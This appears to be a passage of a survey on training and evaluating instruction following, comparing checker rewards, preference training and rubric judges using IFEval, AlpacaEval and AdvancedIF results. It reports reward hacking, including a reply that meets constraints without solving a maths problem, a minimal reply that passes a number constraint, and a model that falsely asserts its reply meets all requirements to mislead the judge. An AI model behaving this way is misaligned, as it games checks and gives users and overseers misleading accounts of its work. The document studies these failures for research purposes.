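Training a model only on the results of rule checks raises its IFEval score but can sharply lower its AlpacaEval score. Preference training raises the AlpacaEval score and often the IFEval score too. Both findings come from testing the same model before and after a stage of training, so they don't depend on comparing models from different developers.

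### Training on checker rewards alone

The clearest evidence comes from the Tülu model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on the constraint types from IFEval and IFTrain. They started with a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example replies, and then DPO. They then trained it with checkers as the only source of reward.

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
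|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| After checker rewards | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

This training lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.2 points, which is more than a third of its value and more than half of what DPO had added. Pyatkin and colleagues write that the training "slightly harms" other results, such as AlpacaEval. That is a fair description of the losses in mathematics and knowledge, but it understates the AlpacaEval loss.

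Shorter replies are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the win rates appear to be length-controlled. The paper's figure for the finished Tülu 3 8B, 34.5%, matches the length-controlled win rate in the *Tülu 3* report (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024).

A model can also do very well on one test and very badly on the other. When applied to a Qwen2.5 7B model with no chat training, the same method produced scores of 87.8% on IFEval and 1.1% on AlpacaEval. An IFEval score near 90% therefore doesn't guarantee useful replies. The low AlpacaEval score doesn't show that checker rewards did any harm, because the model had never learned to chat.

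In *QUBRIC* (2026), a model trained on checker rewards reached 89.4% on IFEval but got worse on Arena-Hard. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on building a language model for a company's own use, describes a similar problem. Rewards rose quickly while replies became much shorter, because the model had learned to satisfy the checkers instead of writing useful answers.

### A reply that meets only the constraints

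Pyatkin and colleagues print one reply from a model that had gone too far in this direction. The prompt is a school problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each. Every cut of 1 yuan in the price sells another 25 pots, and the question is which cut gives the highest daily profit. The prompt also has four constraints:

- Use the word "interview" at least five times.
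- Write at least 972 words.
- Include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".
- Highlight at least six passages.

The problem takes a few lines of algebra. With a cut of x yuan, the profit is (40 − x) × (20 + 25x), which is highest at x = 19.6. The model's reply just repeats the five required words in bold, with no algebra and no answer. If the reply is long enough, it meets all four constraints and gets the full reward.

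This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A leading model can produce similar replies. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request and required exactly five numbers in the reply. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three model judges gave this reply an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the full explanation the model had given without the constraint.

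### Grading replies with the constraint removed

Pyatkin and colleagues also measured how well the replies did the task. They removed the constraint from each prompt and asked GPT-4.1 to score the reply from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. On both IFEval and IFBench prompts, the model's replies scored higher before the checker training than after it. They conclude that the model was better at following the general instruction before the training and better at following the constraints afterward.

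One objection is that such a judge marks down a reply for obeying a rule it wasn't shown. In the photosynthesis example, the user asked for fewer than 100 words. If the judge is shown only "Explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old", it may score a good 90-word reply lower for depth than a 130-word one. Many IFBench constraints distort the prose far more than a word limit does. For example, a paragraph that uses only words of prime-numbered length will read strangely to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

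The flower-shop reply partly answers this objection, because its constraints leave plenty of room to solve the problem and the failure can't be blamed on a hidden rule. But it is a single example, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the training produces such replies.

Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained the same Tülu model and two small Qwen3 models on checker rewards, running each Qwen3 model with and without written-out reasoning. Across these five settings, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average quality score fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, again saw the request without the constraint, so the earlier objection applies to this average too.

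On prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training, quality still fell by 1.26 points. The judge did not see the constraint, but that cannot easily explain this drop, because both replies obeyed it. On prompts where the model met the constraint only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points. Obeying the constraint may account for part of the additional loss.

The same study also used three tests whose judges do get the constraints, along with criteria for the content. The tests have nine measures, so the five settings gave 45 before-and-after comparisons. Training on checkers alone improved the result in only 14. Nine of those improvements came from the two settings with reasoning, and four of the 14 were in format, which is closest to what the checkers reward. So the loss of quality is real, although it appears smaller in models that reason before they answer.

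### Adding a second reward

If a checker doesn't test the content, a developer can add a reward that does. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model for this. For a reply with checker reward V and reward-model score S, the final reward F is

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7;

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7;

F = V, if V ≤ 0.

The threshold of 7 is roughly the average score this reward model gives. In the example below, each constraint in the photosynthesis prompt is worth one point, and the reward model's scores are invented.

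| Reply | V | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, under 100 words, no commas | 2 | 9 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Empty, under 100 words, no commas | 2 | 4 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Clear, 130 words, nine commas | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Clear, 130 words, no commas | 1 | 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

With the checker reward alone, a reply that meets both constraints but explains nothing would score as high as the best reply, and one point higher than a reply that explains the subject well but breaks one constraint. With the combined reward, it scores lower than both. The model still cannot earn the bonus by ignoring the constraints altogether, because a clear reply that meets neither scores zero.

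| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after DPO) | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Checker reward only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Combined reward | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

The combined reward avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but it kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The IFBench gain of 4.5 points is within the margin of error for 300 prompts. These scores come from one run after 1,100 training steps. The paper describes typical runs of about 2,000 steps, so shorter training may partly explain why the gains were smaller.

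Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, added trap instructions to detect when a model is taking shortcuts, and a check on whether the reply serves the intent of the request. They report significantly less reward hacking.

Yoon and colleagues do not use a separate judge. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. They measure how predictable each answer is to that model, given only the request, and use the two values as the ends of a range. During training, a reply that meets at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its predictability falls within the range. A reply above the range earns no bonus.

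The upper limit is necessary because predictable text isn't always good. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded predictability in one Qwen3 model, its replies grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With both limits, the average IFBench score over the five settings rose from 27.0% to 34.6%, and quality stayed about the same, at 4.59. The IFBench gain was again less than half of the gain from checker rewards alone.

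### Mixing checker rewards with other training

Developers rarely train a finished model on constraints alone. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute whose last stage of training combined constraint prompts with mathematics, programming and ordinary chat. A model judge scored the chat replies. In a preliminary experiment with constraint prompts alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on the mixture produced a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

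Training on a mixture didn't always prevent the loss in the final models. Across four Olmo 3 models, this stage raised IFEval by 1.5 to 12.3 points, but AlpacaEval rose by 1.5 points for one model and fell by 2.4 to 9.9 for the other three. When Ettinger and colleagues continued training the largest reasoning model on the same mixture, IFEval rose from 89.0% to 93.8% and IFBench from 47.6% to 68.1%, but AlpacaEval fell from 74.2% to 69.1%.

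Constraint training may not have caused all these losses. The model that fell 9.9 points gained only 1.5 points on IFEval, while its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 35.2% to 67.8%. Training on mathematics could also have changed its chat replies.

A small amount of training on checker rewards may not lower a model's AlpacaEval score. Tülu 3's own final training stage used about 10,000 prompts, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), while Pyatkin and colleagues usually used 60,000 to 100,000. The Tülu 3 stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval and from 33.5% to 34.5% on AlpacaEval.

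### What preference training does to IFEval

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 reports give scores before and after DPO, so they also show the effect of preference training. The Olmo models include "Think" models, which reason before answering, and "Instruct" models, which answer directly.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8% | 81.1% | 12.4% | 33.5% |
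| Tülu 3 405B | 82.4% | 85.0% | 30.4% | 49.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 81.7% | 82.0% | 21.8% | 43.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 87.7% | 87.3% | 42.2% | 69.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 77.9% | 75.9% | 43.9% | 50.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 83.9% | 80.6% | 69.1% | 78.6% |

AlpacaEval scores rose every time, by 7 to 28 points. IFEval scores rose clearly for both Tülu models, barely changed for the Instruct models and fell slightly for the Think models. Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between repeated IFEval runs, so the changes for the Instruct models are no more than noise. The fall for the 32B Think model is uncertain because another table in the same report lists it as 1.4 points instead of 3.3.

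The gains for Tülu are not purely a side effect of learning what people like. Lambert and colleagues included preference pairs made specifically for precise instruction following. What the pairs contain seems to matter a great deal, as Ettinger and colleagues found when they trained one early Olmo model on different sets:

| Preference data | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.2% | 23.8% |
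| The set used for Olmo 2 | 84.5% | 35.2% |
| Replies from newer models, ranked by a newer judge | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| A large model's reply preferred to a small model's | 78.6% | 46.1% |
| Large-over-small pairs plus judged pairs | 83.0% | 49.8% |

Every set raised the AlpacaEval score by at least 11 points, while changes in the IFEval score ranged from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 4.6. The set with the best AlpacaEval score left the IFEval score almost unchanged, so a large gain on one test doesn't require a loss on the other.

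Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, compared training methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. All seven preference methods raised its IFEval score, from 52.7% to between 53.5% and 57.3%. DPO reached 54.9%. The paper's own method, which keeps only examples that several model judges agree on, scored highest. Training the model only to imitate the preferred replies resulted in a score of 52.3%.

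Most of these gains are about the size of the sampling error on 541 prompts. The seven results are more convincing together than individually because they are all in the same direction, although they share a starting model and test prompts. The study provides little evidence about a trade-off with AlpacaEval, because it used the weak text-davinci-003 as the baseline. The model already had a length-controlled win rate of 93.2% before training, which left little room to improve.

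*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also reports small gains for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Four preference methods raised strict accuracy from 32.4% to between 33.8% and 35.1%. These scores are oddly low, since Lambert and colleagues measured 80.6% loose accuracy for the next version of the model. The test may have been set up differently, so this is weak support.

Preference training doesn't always help, even with suitable prompts. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, DPO on constraint data did not improve the constraint scores and made replies about 1.5 times as long. Still, preference training often raises both scores, and none of these experiments showed a loss on IFEval comparable to the 12 points the Tülu model lost on AlpacaEval when trained with checker rewards.

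### Three causes of disagreement

A checker and a judge may score a reply differently because the task and the constraint conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best summary under that rule will probably be worse than one written freely. A model has to give up either some quality or the constraint, so a low mark for quality doesn't mean that it made the wrong choice.

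Of the four models that Pyatkin and colleagues compared on IFBench, Tülu 3 70B was the most likely to do well on both the constraint and the task. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the most likely to meet constraints in replies that the judge scored poorly.

Another cause is that the checker doesn't test content. The flower-shop prompt contains no real conflict, since a model could solve the problem and use the five words. The checker passes the reply because nobody programmed it to look for a solution. Better training can remove this kind of disagreement without lowering either score, but it can't remove a real conflict.

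The judge can also miss a constraint. In the test with the constraint removed, nothing shows the judge that a reply is short because the user asked for a short one. AlpacaEval's judge sees the whole prompt, but it may still overlook a broken limit or give it little weight. Showing the judge a list of the constraints helps with this problem but not with the other two.

The Tülu model probably lost 12 points on AlpacaEval mainly because training with a reward that ignored content changed how it answers ordinary requests. Conflicts and hidden rules can explain little of the loss, because few of AlpacaEval's instructions contain constraints like those in IFEval, and when one does, the judge's prompt includes the constraint.

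That change may not consist only of worse answers. *SciIF* (2026) found that checker rewards improved Qwen3-8B's IFEval results mainly on constraints that penalise extra "helpful" text, such as length limits and banned words. The trained model ended its replies sooner and wrote more densely. A model that does the same on ordinary requests could lose AlpacaEval comparisons because it leaves out things the user needed, or merely because it leaves out elaboration that the judge favours. To find out which, people would have to compare the Tülu model's replies to ordinary requests before and after training.

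## Rubrics: a model judge that checks one requirement at a time

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A judge reads the prompt and a single reply, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Like AlpacaEval, a rubric test can cover requirements that no program can check, such as whether a child would understand an explanation. But the judge answers narrow questions instead of choosing the better of two replies, so it has less opportunity to reward length or polish. The test also needs no baseline reply.

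A rubric for the photosynthesis prompt might look like this, with the verdicts of a careful judge on the two replies:

| Criterion | Clear reply | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply have fewer than 100 words? | No | Yes |
| Does it avoid commas? | No | Yes |
| Does it mention light, water and carbon dioxide? | Yes | No |
| Does it mention that plants make sugar and give off oxygen? | Yes | No |
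| Could a ten-year-old understand it? | Yes | Yes |

Rubric tests report one of two scores. The stricter score is the share of replies that meet every criterion, which corresponds to IFEval's prompt-level accuracy. The other is the share of individual criteria met, like IFEval's instruction-level accuracy. Both replies above get zero on the stricter score and three out of five on the other. A developer can also see from the verdicts which requirements each reply missed, but can't see this from a win rate.

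### Three tests from 2024

InFoBench breaks its 500 instructions into yes-or-no questions, an average of 4.5 each, for a model judge to answer. FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, over five levels of difficulty, to find where a model starts to fail. ComplexBench has 1,150 prompts whose constraints depend on each other. For example, a constraint may apply only under a certain condition, so the judge must first check whether that condition is met. ComplexBench also uses programs for some checks.

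Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, object that InFoBench's criteria are tied to each prompt's task. A model can fail such a criterion because it lacks knowledge, not because it ignored an instruction. The third criterion above has this problem, since a model that knows no biology would fail it. Either kind of failure would dissatisfy a user, but a developer would need a different fix for each.

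### AdvancedIF

Many earlier tests also relied on language models to write the prompts or the criteria. People wrote both for *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Meta released the test in November 2025, and Surge AI supplied the writers. It has 1,645 dialogues in three groups, one of which tests instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer writes before the conversation starts to tell the model how to behave.

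| | Single complex requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 402 | 736 | 507 |
| Average turns | 1.0 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Average criteria | 7.44 | 6.08 | 9.81 |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% |

The judge is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It receives the conversation, the tested model's final reply and the whole list of criteria in one call. A reply earns credit only if it meets all the criteria. GPT-5 had the highest average score across the three groups, at 77.9%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%.

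An example from He and colleagues' training data shows how strict this rule is. The user asks for suggestions for hikes in the Ozarks. The seven criteria include listing five to eight hikes, ordering them from shortest to longest, and putting each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. A human reviewer found that the reply met every criterion except the last of these, because its headers were bold but not italic or underlined. Under AdvancedIF's rule, the reply would score zero.

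The scores are also lower because the writers kept a prompt only if a model's final reply failed to follow the instructions. GPT-5's score therefore doesn't mean that it fails 22% of ordinary requests of this kind. The filter may also lower scores more for models that share the weaknesses of the filtering model, which He and colleagues do not name.

*ComplexIF*, a test from November 2026 with criteria modelled on AdvancedIF's, filters tasks in the opposite direction. It keeps a rubric task only if Claude Opus 4.6 meets every criterion in at least one of up to eight attempts. This ensures that every task has a solution, but it also gives an advantage to Claude Opus 4.6, which came first on these tasks.

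### Later scores and longer lists

In June 2026, LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF* results page listed Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 at 85.0% and MAI-Code-1-Flash at 71.4%. The page doesn't specify the judge or which of AdvancedIF's two scores Microsoft used, so 85.0% may not be comparable with GPT-5's 77.9%.

The choice of score can affect a result more than the choice of model. *QUBRIC* reports 84.2% on AdvancedIF, but this "rubric-level accuracy" is apparently the share of single criteria met, not the share of replies that meet every criterion. AdvancedIF has about 7.6 criteria per dialogue. A model that met each one 84.2% of the time, with independent failures, would meet all of them in only about 27% of its replies. Real failures cluster, so the figure would be higher, but the gap is still large in practice. On the rubric tasks in *ComplexIF*, 14 models met 90.6% of the criteria on average but passed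 between 53.0% and 76.5% of the tasks. Yoon and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting both scores for AdvancedIF's single requests.

The stricter score also depends heavily on the number of criteria. In *ComplexIF*, models passed 75.7% of tasks with one to three criteria but only 28.3% of those with 15 to 20. The share of individual criteria they met stayed between 84% and 93%.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 75 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. The best model in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the tasks. A model can score this low and still meet nearly all the criteria. If its failures were independent and each task had 20 criteria, meeting about 96% of them would give a 40% pass rate. With only 75 prompts, the score has a margin of error of up to about 11 points, which is too wide to rank the top seven models,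 whose scores range from 33.6% to 40.4%.

Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, call AdvancedIF "independently developed", although Surge supplied its prompts and criteria.

### How a judge's errors accumulate

When a reply must meet every criterion, one wrong "no" from the judge is enough to fail it. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a share e of the criteria that a reply has met, and its errors are independent. A perfect reply to a prompt with k criteria then passes with probability

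(1 − e)^k.

For the average number of criteria in each group of AdvancedIF, this gives:

| Met criteria wrongly failed | Earlier turns (6.08) | Single requests (7.44) | System prompt (9.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| 2% | 88% | 86% | 82% |
| 5% | 73% | 68% | 60% |

If the judge were wrong on 2% of requirements, a model that always wrote perfect replies would score about 86% on the single requests. If the errors were not independent, the score could be anywhere between 85% and 98%. The table also shows that judge errors alone would make long rubrics look harder than short ones.

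A judge can err in the other direction too, by overlooking a violation. Suppose it overlooks 30% of them and wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that replies meet. A reply that breaks one of its 7.44 criteria then passes about 26% of the time. If 70 of a model's 100 replies are perfect and the other 30 each break one criterion, the expected score is

70 × 0.86 + 30 × 0.26 = 68.

This is close to the correct score of 70, although the judge gave the wrong verdict on about 18 of the 100 replies. An accurate total score is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right, which matters to anyone who uses those verdicts to find a model's faults or to train it.

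### Agreement between judges and people

He and colleagues compared o3-mini's verdicts with human ones and found an F1 score of 0.723. As in IF-RewardBench, F1 combines precision and recall. They also trained their own judge, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728.

They don't specify whether these F1 scores are for broken or met criteria. Broken ones seem more likely, because if replies met more than about 57% of the criteria, a judge that always answered "met" would score above 0.728 on met criteria. If so, the trained judge did about as well as people in IF-RewardBench, who scored 0.744 on broken criteria, although the two studies used different replies.

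An F1 score can be converted into a rough error rate. If replies break 100 of 1,000 criteria, a judge with recall and precision of 0.728 finds 73 of the violations and wrongly flags 27 of the 900 criteria that the replies met, or 3%. At that rate, a perfect reply judged on 7.44 criteria would pass about 80% of the time. The result depends on the assumed share of broken criteria, but it suggests that the 2% error rate in the earlier example is not too high.

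Judges do much worse on difficult criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started with about 20,700 human-written or human-checked criteria from existing tests, including AdvancedIF, and kept 3,486 on which four model judges had at first disagreed. Criteria on which the four agreed on a second look went into the easy set. Two stronger models judged the rest, and the criteria on which those two agreed went into the hard set.

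Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on broken ones, so a judge that always answered "met" would score 50%. AdvancedIF's judge, o3-mini, scored 87.2% on the easy set and 70.2% on the hard one. GPT-4o scored only 56.0% on the hard set. o3 scored highest there, at 84.8%, but this result is partly circular because o3 was one of the two models that decided the labels. In a sample of 160, people agreed with the labels 85% of the time. The study left out every criterion on which the judges agreed from the start, so these figures are not typical error rates.

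In the same study, GPT-4.1 with reasoning reached 82.2% when it judged one criterion per call and 70.4% when it judged the full list in one call. AdvancedIF uses the less accurate full-list method, which takes 1,645 calls to test a model, compared with about 12,400 if each criterion had its own call.

Separate calls also made the judges' scores more alike. Three judges scored the same replies from a small Qwen model. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they used the full list without reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they used separate calls with reasoning.

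Scores still depend on the choice of judge, even when the judges are among the newest models. *ComplexIF* had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B judge the same replies, and changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of the criteria, but some of that agreement was by chance, since replies met about 90% of the criteria. The three judges still ranked the 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. A rubric score is therefore more useful for comparing models under the same judge than as an absolute measure.

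### Replies written to obey or to break a constraint

Another way to test a judge is to give it replies for which the right answer is known in advance. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, they told two strong models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, to each write one reply that obeyed the constraint and another that broke it. Four judges then checked every reply.

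| Judge | Obeying replies wrongly failed | Violating replies wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 15.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.9% | 1.3% |

These judges were too strict, whereas most judges in MCJudgeBench were too generous. The way the replies were produced may explain the difference. A model told to break a constraint probably does so blatantly, which is easier to catch than an accidental violation. A model told to obey a constraint may also fail, in which case the judge is right to reject the reply. Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of the replies by hand, so they probably overstate the number of wrongful fails.

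The rates are also hard to reconcile with AdvancedIF's results. If o3-mini wrongly failed each met criterion 8.9% of the time, independently of the others, even perfect replies to the single requests would pass only half the time, yet GPT-5 scored 86.9% on them. So o3-mini must either make fewer of these errors on those criteria or make most of them in a few replies.

SEQUOR uses GPT-OSS 120B to judge conversations of 50 turns, with constraints taken from real chats. When a single constraint applied throughout, the tested models' average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. When the number of constraints grew from one to three during the conversation, average accuracy fell by 63%.

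Judge errors could account for part of the second fall. With an error rate of 11.5%, perfect replies would pass 88.5% of the time under one constraint but 69% under three, a fall of 22% without any change in the model. This explanation doesn't apply to conversations with a single constraint, unless the judge becomes less reliable as the conversations get longer.

### Programs for counting, judges for meaning

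A program can check some criteria in place of the model judge. In the photosynthesis rubric, a program could check the word limit and the commas, and the judge could decide the other three. Several tests now divide the criteria this way.

*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines 795 everyday questions with 47 types of constraint in 23 languages. Programs check 32 of the types, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the rest, such as style and tone. The programs allow for differences between languages, such as Bengali numerals and the wider punctuation marks of Chinese and Japanese. On a sample, people agreed with the judge 97.3% of the time in widely used languages and 94.6% in those with the fewest digital resources.

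MaXIFE uses the terms "strict" and "loose" differently from IFEval. Its loose score gives partial credit for a constraint that a reply partly meets, while its strict score counts only full compliance. For example, if four constraints earn 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 points, the loose score is 50% and the strict score is 25%. Unlike IFEval's loose score, neither involves cleaning up the reply before checking it.

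Purpura and colleagues put up to 20 constraints in each of 4,000 prompts for business writing. Programs check format, vocabulary and sentence structure, and GPT-4o-mini judges constraints on meaning and legal risk. The models differed widely on constraints checked by programs. When told to put the body text in a list with dashes, Llama 3.3 70B did so 99% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only 7%. By contrast, all seven models scored at least 99% on having a clear purpose and avoiding contradictions, which GPT-4o-mini judged.

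Such uniform scores may mean that the constraints are easy or that the judge is lenient. In a sample of 250 replies, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts.

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the division of labour directly. They used a reward-model test that is also called IFBench but is separate from the benchmark of that name. It requires picking the reply that better follows an instruction. The judge was QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model.

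| Method | Countable constraints | Other constraints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Programs and judge | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Picking a reply at random would give 50%. Some results are lower, presumably because a method gets no credit when it gives both replies the same verdict. The combination matched the better method on each kind of constraint. The judge was especially poor at checking keywords and lengths.

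Peng and colleagues then used the same methods to compute rewards for training the Tülu 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not DPO. About 78% of the constraints in the training prompts needed a judge. CFBench is another rubric test.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Programs only | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7% | 70.0% |
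| Programs and judge | 84.5% | 72.0% |

Using programs alone lowered the CFBench score, while the combined reward raised both scores and increased AlpacaEval from 7.9% to 22.0%. This gain isn't directly comparable with the Tülu model's 12-point loss on AlpacaEval, because that model had already gone through DPO and started from a higher score. The finished Tülu 3, trained with both DPO and checker rewards, reached 39.9% in the same evaluation, so the combined reward didn't replace preference training.

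Programs and judges can also agree on which models are better. *ComplexIF* has a second set of tasks with constraints from IFBench, and programs check all of these constraints. The rankings of 14 models on the two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. But the models differed widely in strength, and the commercial ones reasoned before answering while most of the others did not. Both differences tend to raise such a correlation.

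### What the list leaves out

A rubric can include requirements on both form and content, which reduces but does not remove the trade-off between a reliable test and one that measures quality. The empty reply about photosynthesis passes both kinds of IFEval check but fails two of the rubric's criteria. However, someone still has to choose the criteria, and the choice affects the score.

The way an author divides the requirements can change which reply wins. In the photosynthesis rubric, both replies met three of the five criteria. If the author splits the third criterion into separate ones for light, water and carbon dioxide, the clear reply meets five out of seven (71%) and the empty one three out of seven (43%). Splitting the criteria on form would favour the empty reply instead.

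Rubric writers also differ in which requirements they list. He et al. trained a model to write rubrics and compared its criteria with those human experts wrote for the same prompts. The F1 score was 0.790, so roughly a fifth of the criteria had no counterpart on the other list.

The wording of a criterion also matters. Mehta and colleagues describe a criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration". The judge failed a poem for the words "his heart", so the rubric writer had to define alliteration more precisely. In another example, a user reading an economics article in Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric writer who takes the request too literally might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, although the user is clearly past that stage.

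The judge scores only the qualities listed in the rubric. The rubric for hikes in the Ozarks covers the order and format of the walking times but not whether they are correct. This is partly by design, since AdvancedIF's writers avoided prompts that overlap with other abilities, such as factual accuracy. To make verdicts more reliable, Canaverde and colleagues also removed constraints on which their judges often disagreed. They give "Write a creative response" as an example of what this filter is meant to exclude. AlpacaEval's judge can consider creativity or a wrong walking time even if they aren't listed, although it may misjudge both.

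Training makes such gaps more serious, because a model can learn to exploit them. In early experiments by He and colleagues, a model began adding claims that its reply met all the requirements, which misled the judge. When asked for five jokes for a kindergarten class, one version of the model explained after each joke which requirements the joke met, then printed all five again. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric: the reply must not contain odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and it must not break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem, but they could write those criteria only after seeing what the model did.

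Whether rubric training improves general quality depends on what the criteria cover. In *QUBRIC*, training with a reward based on rubrics for the original prompts lowered a model's score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.0% to 68.6%. Rewriting the prompts around key points that a judge could check raised the score to 76.5%, but the IFEval score fell by 1.7 points.
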